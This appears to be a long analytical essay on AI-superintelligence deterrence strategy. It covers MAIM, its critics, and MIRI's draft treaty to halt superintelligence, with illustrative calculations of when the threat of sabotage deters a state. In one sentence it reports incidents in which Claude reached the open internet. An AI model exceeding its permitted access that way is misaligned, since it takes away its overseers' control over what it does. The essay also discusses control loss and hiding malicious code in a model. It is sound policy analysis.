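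The United States and the Soviet Union responded with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It limited each country to two areas with missile defences, and a 1974 protocol reduced that to one. In effect, each side agreed to remain exposed to the other's missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same reasoning when they advise against hardening AI projects, with a protected data centre in place of the missile shield. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

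MAD lets a country own nuclear weapons but threatens retaliation if it uses them. Under MAIM, however, rivals act before the superintelligence exists, because afterwards they might be unable to. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison seems closer than the one with MAD but less reassuring, because the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

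A simple calculation shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a state would gain *G* from a successful bid and lose *L* if its rivals stopped it, compared with making no bid at all. If the probability of being stopped is *s*, the bid is worth

(1 − s)G − sL,

which is negative when *s* is greater than G / (G + L). Let *G* be 10 in both of the following cases. In a nuclear war, *L* is enormous. If it is 1,000, a chance of retaliation of just 1 per cent is enough to deter an attack. If the only penalty is a wrecked AI project, *L* might be 2, and the chance of successful sabotage has to be above 83 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the contrast would survive large changes in them.

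Strategists call the first kind of deterrence punishment and the second kind denial. MAIM relies mainly on denial, so it needs sabotage to succeed most of the time, which is why the paper stresses keeping projects vulnerable. If hardening cut the chance of successful sabotage from 90 to 60 per cent, the value of a bid in this example would rise from −0.8 to 2.8, and the state would go ahead. The upper steps of the ladder add some punishment, because wider hostilities increase *L*, but they also increase the risk of the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

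Fear of losing control also helps deter a bid. Suppose a government thinks it has a 50% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and considers failure as bad as success is good. Then *G* is zero, and even a small chance of sabotage makes the bid a losing one. MAIM can therefore deter a government that already takes the danger seriously more easily than one that is confident of staying in control.

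Wildeford and Delaney compare MAD and MAIM on seven points, including the visibility of an attack and the certainty of a response, and conclude that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these comparisons judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. To retaliate, for example, a country has to know who attacked it, but to disable a rival's project it only has to know where the project is. They also expect less of MAIM than of MAD, since MAIM only has to prevent a destabilising race for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

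MAIM is also less mutual than its name suggests. Two nuclear powers can each destroy the other, but a state with no advanced AI project of its own has nothing comparable to lose if it sabotages someone else's. The argument still holds without this symmetry, as long as whoever bids for dominance is vulnerable to someone able and willing to act.

### Which actors the strategy trusts

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three strategies: leaving developers alone, a monopoly held by one state, and a moratorium, which they do not expect states to keep voluntarily. They call their alternative the Multipolar Strategy, in which several powers hold advanced AI and none dominates. Deterrence is one of its three parts, and the other two, nonproliferation and competitiveness, are about who should have powerful AI short of superintelligence.

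Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling. Developers would secure their models' weights and build in safeguards that detect and refuse malicious requests. Hendrycks and colleagues base this approach on existing controls for nuclear material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

The plan treats superpowers and terrorists differently because deterrence works only on actors with something to lose. A superpower has cities, an economy and an AI industry, while a terrorist group may have none of these and may not care about its own survival. Hendrycks thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping chips from such groups, much as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material. He writes in his post that denying chips to powerful states is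 worth considering, but that the paper focuses on rogue states and non-state actors.

The paper calls the governments that may hold powerful AI "responsible states", and "responsible" here seems to mean little more than prudent. Hendrycks, speaking to Frazier, used "rogue actors" for terrorists and for others who are imprudent, irrational or careless of their own survival. By that standard, an authoritarian government can be responsible as long as threats work on it. The plan does not require anyone to trust China's intentions towards the United States or American intentions towards China.

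Competitiveness covers using AI to strengthen a country's army and economy. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend AI-enabled weapons, careful use of AI in military command, domestic production of advanced chips, legal rules for AI agents, and measures to limit the political effects of rapid automation. Hendrycks expects rivalry to continue in areas such as robots, chips and drones, where winning would not let one country dominate the others. He compares this to the later Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed without seeking a nuclear monopoly.

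The two kinds of competition may be hard to separate when it comes to chips. Hendrycks described the United States and China in 2025 as roughly equal in AI except for the American advantage in chips. More than 90 per cent of the value in the chip supply chain came from the West and its allies, but the chain ended in Taiwan. He cited forecasts of at least a 20 per cent chance that China would invade the island during the decade. Washington could see new factories at home as protection against losing Taiwan's supply, but Beijing could see them as a way to sustain a lead that might later produce a monopoly.

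The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety promoted the strategy as a way "to ensure U.S. leadership", among other goals. This doesn't necessarily contradict the paper, since a country can lead in AI without having power over everyone else. But deterrence is supposed to begin when a lead becomes dangerous, and a rival may consider a lead dangerous much earlier than the leader does.

The strategy therefore rules out trusting any sole winner, but it allows several states to have powerful AI if they can restrain each other. Only a hurried attempt at superintelligence is off limits to every state, because even a well-intentioned one could lose control. Hendrycks would accept a later attempt under multilateral supervision, so this is not a permanent ban.

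This combination partly addresses the fears of both incompetence and abuse. MAIM would stop everyone from attempting the most dangerous work, and would let several powers keep less dangerous AI. But the restraint comes from outside each country, so a government that used AI against its own citizens without threatening anyone abroad might not cross any rival's red line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether MAIM might concentrate power in a way that helps a small group take over.

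Smaller countries also get less from the plan than the word "multipolar" suggests. A state that can disable a superpower's project has something like a veto over superintelligence, but most states lack that ability. Their safety depends on another state using its veto in time.

### A description or a proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position and that governments should preserve and improve it. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs these two claims, and the reader who defended it in the comments agreed that it could have been clearer. In that reader's account, the descriptive claim is that states can cripple each other's large AI projects and have reason to do so when the gap or the danger grows large enough. The recommendation is that states should keep those projects vulnerable as technology changes.

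Hendrycks's wording has varied. His post said that states were "already approaching" a dynamic similar to MAD. In the podcast two weeks later, he said he was describing where the world might be in the future and was not claiming that China was talking about such a strategy. In September, he and Khoja used the name MAIM for the more stable arrangement they wanted, which they contrasted with a default of "unstructured preemption". The most defensible reading is that the vulnerability already existed in 2025 but there was no working system of deterrence.

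The distinction affects how governments should respond. If rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance whatever anyone recommends, an American government that dislikes MAIM cannot opt out of it by racing. In practice, it can only choose between a dangerous standoff and a better organised one. If MAIM is only a proposal, a government has other options, and the first state to threaten sabotage creates a danger rather than managing an existing one.

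The two claims also need different evidence. States' behavior can confirm or refute the description, while the recommendation depends on whether the world would be safer with MAIM than without it. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter challenged the description by asking why there was no visible sign of sabotage by 2025, if rational adversaries should already have been sabotaging American projects. Perhaps no project had yet crossed a red line, or foreign governments had not thought about the matter, or they expected to steal whatever the Americans built. Covert sabotage might also have gone unnoticed. The lack of known attacks fits all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence for or against the description.

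A curator of the forum where Hendrycks published his post admired the paper's candour but thought it was attempting a self-fulfilling prophecy by presenting what its authors wanted to happen as inevitable. This criticism has some merit, because deterrence depends on belief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it. Each must think that its rivals see advanced AI as either extremely dangerous or decisive, and would act accordingly. Persuading officials in both Washington and Beijing of this would make the paper's description more accurate, but persuading only Washington could leave the United States threatening a government that does not understand what it has done wrong.

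## Conditions for the threat of sabotage to work

Threats of sabotage could fail even if the governments making them believe in MAIM. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique in April 2025, drew seven conditions for success from the general theory of deterrence. A state must be unable to build superintelligence without crossing the red line. Its rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain where it lies. They must also have the means and the will to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must exceed what the state building superintelligence stands to gain, and that state must take both into account. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is that its red lines are unclear and hard to monitor.

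Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised similar objections at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the American government. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several critics at once in September 2025. Some of their replies are strong, but sabotage has to succeed at every stage, so a strong reply about one condition doesn't help if another condition fails.

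### Seeing a dangerous project

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that computing power, chips and data centres may be poor guides to how close a project is to superintelligence. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much and are harder to observe. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending far less than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

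Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for dominance, sabotage it and provoke retaliation. If American spies missed an important new model design, the United States might act too late.

False accusations could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one of 20 large AI projects has crossed the red line, and an intelligence agency recognises such a project 90 per cent of the time but wrongly accuses a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. On average, the agency would make 0.9 correct accusations and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of its accusations would be wrong. It could wait for better evidence, but a real offender would use the time to get further ahead.

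Even developers have trouble judging their own models. MIRI's essay notes that developers cannot reliably predict how good the next model will be at finding software flaws, and that better tools can make a model considerably more capable after training. In 2026 Anthropic had to search its records to find three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. A foreign agency working from intercepted messages and stolen documents would usually know less than the developer.

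Inspections would help, though Abecassis sees a circularity. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten the rival's other AI projects, or things unrelated to AI, until the rival admitted inspectors. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist the blackmail.

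Arnold notes in an AI Frontiers article that the access a state needs to spy on a project's progress may also let it steal the work, so the target may see the spying as an attempt to win the race. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced than they are.

A state cannot deter a project it does not know about. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not solve the deterrence problem.

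### Agreeing what is forbidden

AI research becomes automated gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is a distinct event. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem: a state can approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a confrontation. It is also hard to draw a line between AI research and other work because, as MIRI's essay observes, a model trained to be better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too.

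Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. They have not said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behaviour. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot down a jet, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that NATO would never do so.

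These examples show that vague threats can work, but AI research is a harder case. Nobody normally needs to attack a foreign power grid, so what the United States threatens to punish is clearly different from normal behaviour. AI companies, however, automate their research because doing so is useful and profitable. Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7 in 2026 fits the gradual pattern that the critics describe. Fully autonomous research would cross Hendrycks and Khoja's red line, but a rival would still have to decide how much human involvement made a project acceptable.

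The two sides must also agree that sabotage is a legitimate response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance deserves that description more. They add that norms change with strategic circumstances, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms could change, but until they do, the target may treat a limited act of sabotage as unprovoked aggression.

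MIRI's alternative is to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily and would have more time to respond. But such a ban would cover much harmless and valuable work, and a state would have to threaten force over activities that many companies now consider routine. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier red lines if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, and think their proposed inspections would help states enforce those lines.

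### Having time to act

Abecassis worries that a recursion might finish before rivals could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they think leaves plenty of time for sabotage.

Even months may leave little time to respond. In Hendrycks and colleagues' example, recursion speeds up AI development tenfold. If a rival took two months to confirm what was happening and agree on a response, the project would by then have made as much progress as it would have made in 20 months at the old pace. Governments would also have to decide quickly on uncertain evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the American government after the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was available.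 Those who believed that the first country to have AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Being too quick to attack could make both sides less safe. If each government thinks the other will attack it as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

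Some have argued that the threat of sabotage might encourage states to move faster. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the point that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack. For example, a state that expected sabotage in six months might try to reach superintelligence in five.

Mazarr doubts that anyone will make such a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with some discoveries needing years of testing and manufacturing before they become useful. This would give rivals more time, but it would also weaken their reason to attack, because no single advance would let one state dominate the rest. Delaney argues that if AI improves too quickly, China may notice too late, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may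 never gain a decisive lead. MAIM therefore works best if progress takes months or years.

The small gap between published American and Chinese models in December 2026 is some evidence for Mazarr's view, but it is not conclusive because the argument for MAIM concerns a recursion that has not yet happened.

### Stopping the project for long enough

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers monitor a model closely during training and, according to MIRI's essay, could return to an earlier version and resume if someone interfered with it. Attacks on hardware may also miss much of their target. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips may differ in type, location and operator, which would make a complete attack harder still.

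Critics at RAND doubt that either country could carry out the sabotage with conventional weapons. Mazarr writes that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that the most advanced work needs a few very large data centres, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The disagreement depends partly on how much a saboteur has to destroy. To stop one recursion, the saboteur would have to disable enough data centres that the work could not move elsewhere, but not every data centre in the country.

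In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, so commercial data centres are no longer a purely hypothetical military target. But the attacks are weak evidence that China would bomb an American AI project in peacetime, or that doing so would stop it, because Iran was already in a conflict, the buildings were outside American territory, and Iran did not appear to be trying to stop a superintelligence project.

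Delaney also describes how China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which could make the United States afraid to use the model for military purposes. A more extreme method is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics and power grids across much of the country. Delaney thinks this could delay AI development by years, but considers such extreme measures much less likely than cyberattacks.

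The delay needed depends on the size of the lead. Delaney counts sabotage as significant if it delays American AI development by at least six months. A six-month delay would more than erase a three-month lead, but it would matter much less to a project several years ahead. A state facing a determined rival would also have to repeat its attacks.

In tabletop exercises and in a mathematical model, sabotage became a normal part of the AI race instead of a threat that prevented it. Abecassis has seen exercises in which players acting as the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides kept developing AI, only more slowly. He had not seen a game in which even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes halted development, though he acknowledges that this is a limited sample. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches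 a similar result with a simple model of the race, in which the two countries end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would give them the most economic growth.

A state must also be willing to attack a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 nuclear policy document in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If such threats do deter, they may also deter the cyberattacks that MAIM relies on. Small, covert attacks would carry less risk of retaliation, but they are the least likely to stop a large project.

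### Making racing cost more than abstaining

Rehman and colleagues also argued that a state racing to build advanced AI might have little to lose by ignoring the threat. A state that obeys gives up its AI programme, and one that doesn't may have its programme destroyed. If these outcomes are equally bad, the state might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

The formula that compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence also fits this objection, with one change. The loss from being stopped now includes only the cost beyond losing the project, *C*, because a state that abstains gives up the project too. If *G* is the expected gain from an undisturbed race, racing is a bad bet only when the chance of successful sabotage, *s*, satisfies

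s > G / (G + C).

The following table uses illustrative figures, with *G* set at 50. The middle column assumes that sabotage ends the project. The last column assumes that sabotage only delays it and the racer still gets 40 per cent of the gain, so the threshold becomes *G* / (0.6*G* + *C*).

| Cost beyond losing the project (*C*) | Chance of success needed if sabotage ends the project | Chance needed if sabotage only delays it |
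|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.83 | Cannot deter |
| 0 | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

When the extra loss *C* is zero, the racer ends up no worse off than if it had abstained, even if sabotage is certain. When *C* is 10 and sabotage only causes delay, the racer still does better by racing, because what it keeps is worth more than the extra loss.

The objection is weaker if the threat covers only part of a country's AI work. Under MAIM, a state could avoid sabotage by giving up recursion, while keeping its data centres and selling the AI it already had. A missile attack would destroy things the state could have kept by doing so, so *C* could be large. Covert interference with a single training run would make *C* much smaller. More destructive attacks therefore deter better but are also more likely to start a war.

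Fear of a rival also makes racing more attractive. Suppose a state that abstains faces an expected loss of 50 because its rival might win, and that it would avoid this loss by winning the race. The benefit of success is then 100 instead of 50. With *C* at 50, the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter the state rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Assurance that the rival was also abstaining would lower this threshold, which is one reason Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections as well as threats.

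The value of *s* depends on all the earlier conditions. A rival has to notice the project, decide that it has crossed the line, attack in time and do enough damage. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding when the previous ones have, *s* is 0.9^4, or about 0.66. That is enough to deter the racer in the table's first row, even if sabotage only causes delay. If each has an 80 per cent chance, *s* is about 0.41, which is too low to deter the racer in any row.

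Governments may not choose the option with the best average outcome. According to MIRI's essay, cautious leaders might refuse a gamble that looks good on average if it could cost them a huge investment or start a war. But leaders who think a rival is about to gain permanent dominance might accept risks they would normally avoid.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter. Threats against recursion might push a determined racer towards less dangerous methods. The racer would also have to divert money from research to protection. A slower or safer race would be a benefit, but somebody might still win it.

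### Delaney's estimate

Delaney puts rough probabilities on three steps of the argument, assuming that the United States leads and China is the one threatening sabotage. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he puts the chance that China would delay American development by at least six months at about 60 per cent. If that happened too, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives

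0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25.

His figures also imply about a 17 per cent chance (0.70 × 0.60 × 0.40) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. That outcome could be worse than an undeterred race. These figures are one analyst's judgments, and the results are sensitive to small changes in them. If each of the three steps had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three happening would be 51 per cent.

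The 25 per cent figure is the chance that MAIM arises, and Delaney treats it as a separate question whether the standoff would last for years without one country secretly trying to break out. A low chance of MAIM arising does not by itself settle whether governments should encourage it. Delaney thinks that depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers learn to control AI, and how a future shared between the United States and China compares with one that the United States dominated. He expects reasonable people to disagree about all three.

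### Governments and their advisers since 2025

MAIM does not appear to have become official policy in Washington or Beijing, and Mazarr writes that neither side seems to be thinking in these terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition and do not see a strategic defeat approaching. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley. A government has little reason to risk war over AI unless it expects AI to leave it at a rival's mercy.

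The leaders of the two countries discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The governments could use it to explain their red lines, though having a channel would not mean they agree on what would justify sabotage.

Some American analysts want the government to prepare for attacks. In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to block a Chinese AGI project, though he warns that the moment AGI emerges may be impossible to observe. He has also discussed military strikes on Chinese data centres. *Quick Luddite Notes*, by ludditus, quotes a South China Morning Post article in which Stokes says American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

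CNAS, which is outside the government, also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer China's AGI if China builds it first. Unlike MAIM, its recommendations include no matching limit on American projects, so an attack on those terms would protect American leadership.

RAND's research suggests that leading states may be especially tempted to attack. The RAND report *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines when a state might use force to stop a rival from becoming more powerful. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, it considers the expected shift in power, the effectiveness and drawbacks of different kinds of attack, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a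 lasting benefit from being first. In an earlier version of the study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash considered preventive war unlikely overall, but thought a state more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

If that is right, persuading leaders that AI could give one state total dominance makes MAIM's threats of sabotage more credible, but it also makes an unnecessary war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that leaders will come to this belief anyway as AI improves, and that agreed warnings and limited responses are safer than improvised attacks. This answer is persuasive if a race is already unstable, but less so if, as Mazarr thinks, most leaders would otherwise see AI as a gradual competition.

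Several RAND researchers recommend making AI projects less vulnerable to attack. The report on preventive attack suggests dispersing and hardening data centres and building spare capacity, so that an attacker would gain less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient and improving defences against AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate, whereas MAIM would base stability on the ability to attack first.

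Whether AI projects should stay vulnerable to sabotage or be protected from it depends largely on how quickly one country could pull ahead. If progress is gradual, protecting projects could reassure both sides that neither can cripple the other. But if recursive self-improvement could give one country a decisive lead within months, protection would remove its rivals' last chance to stop it.

### How a failed threat produces a leader

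A project could escape sabotage because it was hidden, too well protected, or too fast for rivals to stop. Its owner would then have the monopoly that MAIM was supposed to prevent. The other states would have few options left, since the strategy depends on stopping a superintelligence before it exists.

The threat may also change which project wins. A company that works in one large data centre and publishes its progress is easy to sabotage. A government that expects sabotage has reason to move the work underground, spread it among several sites and tell fewer people about it. If attacks stop the visible projects and miss the secret ones, the leader will be a project that outsiders know little about and few insiders can challenge. That outcome should particularly worry people who distrust every leader's intentions.

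Hendrycks and Khoja answer that hiding and hardening a project takes time and money, and that rivals would probably notice and object before the work was finished. This is plausible while advanced AI needs very large data centres, but less so if better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips or across many smaller sites. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could also reject MAIM openly, by protecting and concealing its projects and threatening massive retaliation for any attack. They consider this risky, but note that it would keep a decisive American victory possible.

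A state could use sabotage to become the leader by disabling its rivals' projects while continuing its own. Delaney expects that China would probably provoke escalation if it tried this against the United States, so it would have reason to restrain its own development too. This restraint depends on the victim's ability to retaliate. If a superpower could disable a smaller country's data centres at little risk, the threat of sabotage could keep that country from developing advanced AI without restraining the superpower.

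## A treaty to halt work on superintelligence

A treaty that stops all work on superintelligence is the most direct response to the fear that nobody is competent to control it. If every builder would lose control, however careful, a country's own project would endanger it as much as a rival's would, and no country would gain by finishing first.

By the same reasoning, the halt must be worldwide, since one remaining project would be enough to cause disaster. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The six-month estimate already looks too long, because the best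 Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in December 2026.

### From a magazine article to a petition

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the argument to a wide audience in TIME magazine in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had just published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, because he expected that a sufficiently powerful AI built under present conditions would kill everyone.

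*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, limits the claim in its title to a superintelligence built with methods and an understanding of AI like today's. The book is therefore an argument for waiting until people understand AI much better, not for a permanent ban.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories, who did not have to agree that superintelligence would kill everyone, were a varied group. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. More than 71,000 people have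 signed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' own polling found that 64 per cent of people agreed with the statement and 5 per cent preferred the status quo. The poll suggests that a prohibition would be popular, but it does not show whether many people would change their vote over it.

The condition of scientific consensus tests whether scientists can control a superintelligence. Requiring public buy-in as well would let people refuse even a controllable one, perhaps because they distrusted whoever would own it.

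Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries refuse risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, which is more than 30,000 times lower than 10 per cent.

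This version of the argument is easier to accept, but the builder's identity matters again, because a careful builder may run a lower risk than a reckless one. Supporters of a halt then have to show that no builder could make the risk low enough, and that a halt would not give the lead to someone worse.

### What the draft agreement would forbid

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed proposal for a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce it in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to their book. They write that members of Congress had asked them for concrete proposals, and they describe the draft as a starting point that may contain foolish mistakes. At a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues presented the draft as one form the Statement's prohibition could take.

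The draft treaty's first article bars states from developing superintelligence, letting anyone within their borders develop it, or permitting work that "materially" advances towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. A state would not have to prove what a rival intended, which avoids much of the vagueness of MAIM's red lines. However, some harmless projects would also count as violations.

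The limits cover training, chips and research.

| | Forbidden | Allowed under supervision | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models | Training above a compute cap | Medium-sized training runs, and exceptions for uses such as medicine | Small training runs |
| Existing models | Extensive further training | Running them in monitored data centres | Running them on small clusters |
| Chips | Large clusters outside monitored sites | Large clusters at monitored sites, and making new chips | Small clusters |
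| Research | Work that officials classify as banned | Work that officials classify as controlled | Specific applications, such as drug discovery |

A medium-sized training run would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A cluster counts as "large" if it has more computing power than about $500,000 would have bought in 2025, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. Most people could therefore keep using AI much as they do now, but companies could not train better general-purpose models.

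### Restricting research

A limit on computing power alone would not freeze AI, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer would need only 1/243 as much after five years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

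The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI;
- ways to train large models across scattered, unmonitored sites;
- better techniques for making AI chips; and
- designs for faster or more efficient chips.

Officials would classify each project in these areas as banned or controlled. States could not fund, publish or teach banned research, and they would have to monitor controlled research and open it to international review.

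Critics can fairly object that nobody knows where to draw this line, because a method that helps a model discover drugs may also help it reason about everything else. Scher and colleagues reply that a standing body of experts could settle hard cases and update the categories. The United States has done something similar since 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. But American courts have never settled whether that rule violates freedom of speech. A magazine challenged it in 1979 by trying to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case.

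Enforcement would also be uneven. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so intelligence agencies could track many of the critical staff. They acknowledge that a handful of people exploring an entirely different approach to AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The ban would probably slow mainstream research a great deal, because most researchers want legal jobs and published papers, but someone could still make a breakthrough in private.

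### Who decides, and how states join or leave

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only when all members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would handle daily operations under a Director-General, whom the council would appoint for four years and could recall. The technical body could revise the compute limits and the boundaries of restricted research, subject to a veto by any council member. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

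Other countries could propose amendments and attend a conference every three years, but only the council could adopt amendments. The council could also admit new members. Scher and colleagues defend its small size by arguing that the United States and China will dominate any AI agreement anyway, and that fewer members can respond faster.

The mutual veto helps a plan that trusts no actor because a new government in one country could not loosen the limits alone, but it also prevents either country from tightening them alone. A short-notice inspection of a suspicious site would also need the whole council's approval, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. To partly make up for this, the draft gives both countries all the technical body's information, and their intelligence agencies are expected to make independent checks.

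States would have practical reasons to join, since members could own large clusters of AI chips under supervision, while nonmembers would have great difficulty buying any. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow the two superpowers, with sanctions for some that refuse. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its political status makes membership awkward. It already follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepts international inspections without belonging to the treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

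A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, other states could still act against it. These terms would be hard to impose on a determined state. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions, and the United States or China would be far harder to coerce.

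### Whether a moratorium has to be toothless

Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a moratorium in March 2025, eight months before MIRI published its draft. They argued that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They called a treaty without verification "toothless" and predicted that states would break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

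On paper, the draft meets most of these objections. Its obligations are binding, and members must admit inspectors to their data centres. Article XII allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes against anyone building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider this deterrence essential, so they agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that a treaty must be backed by force.

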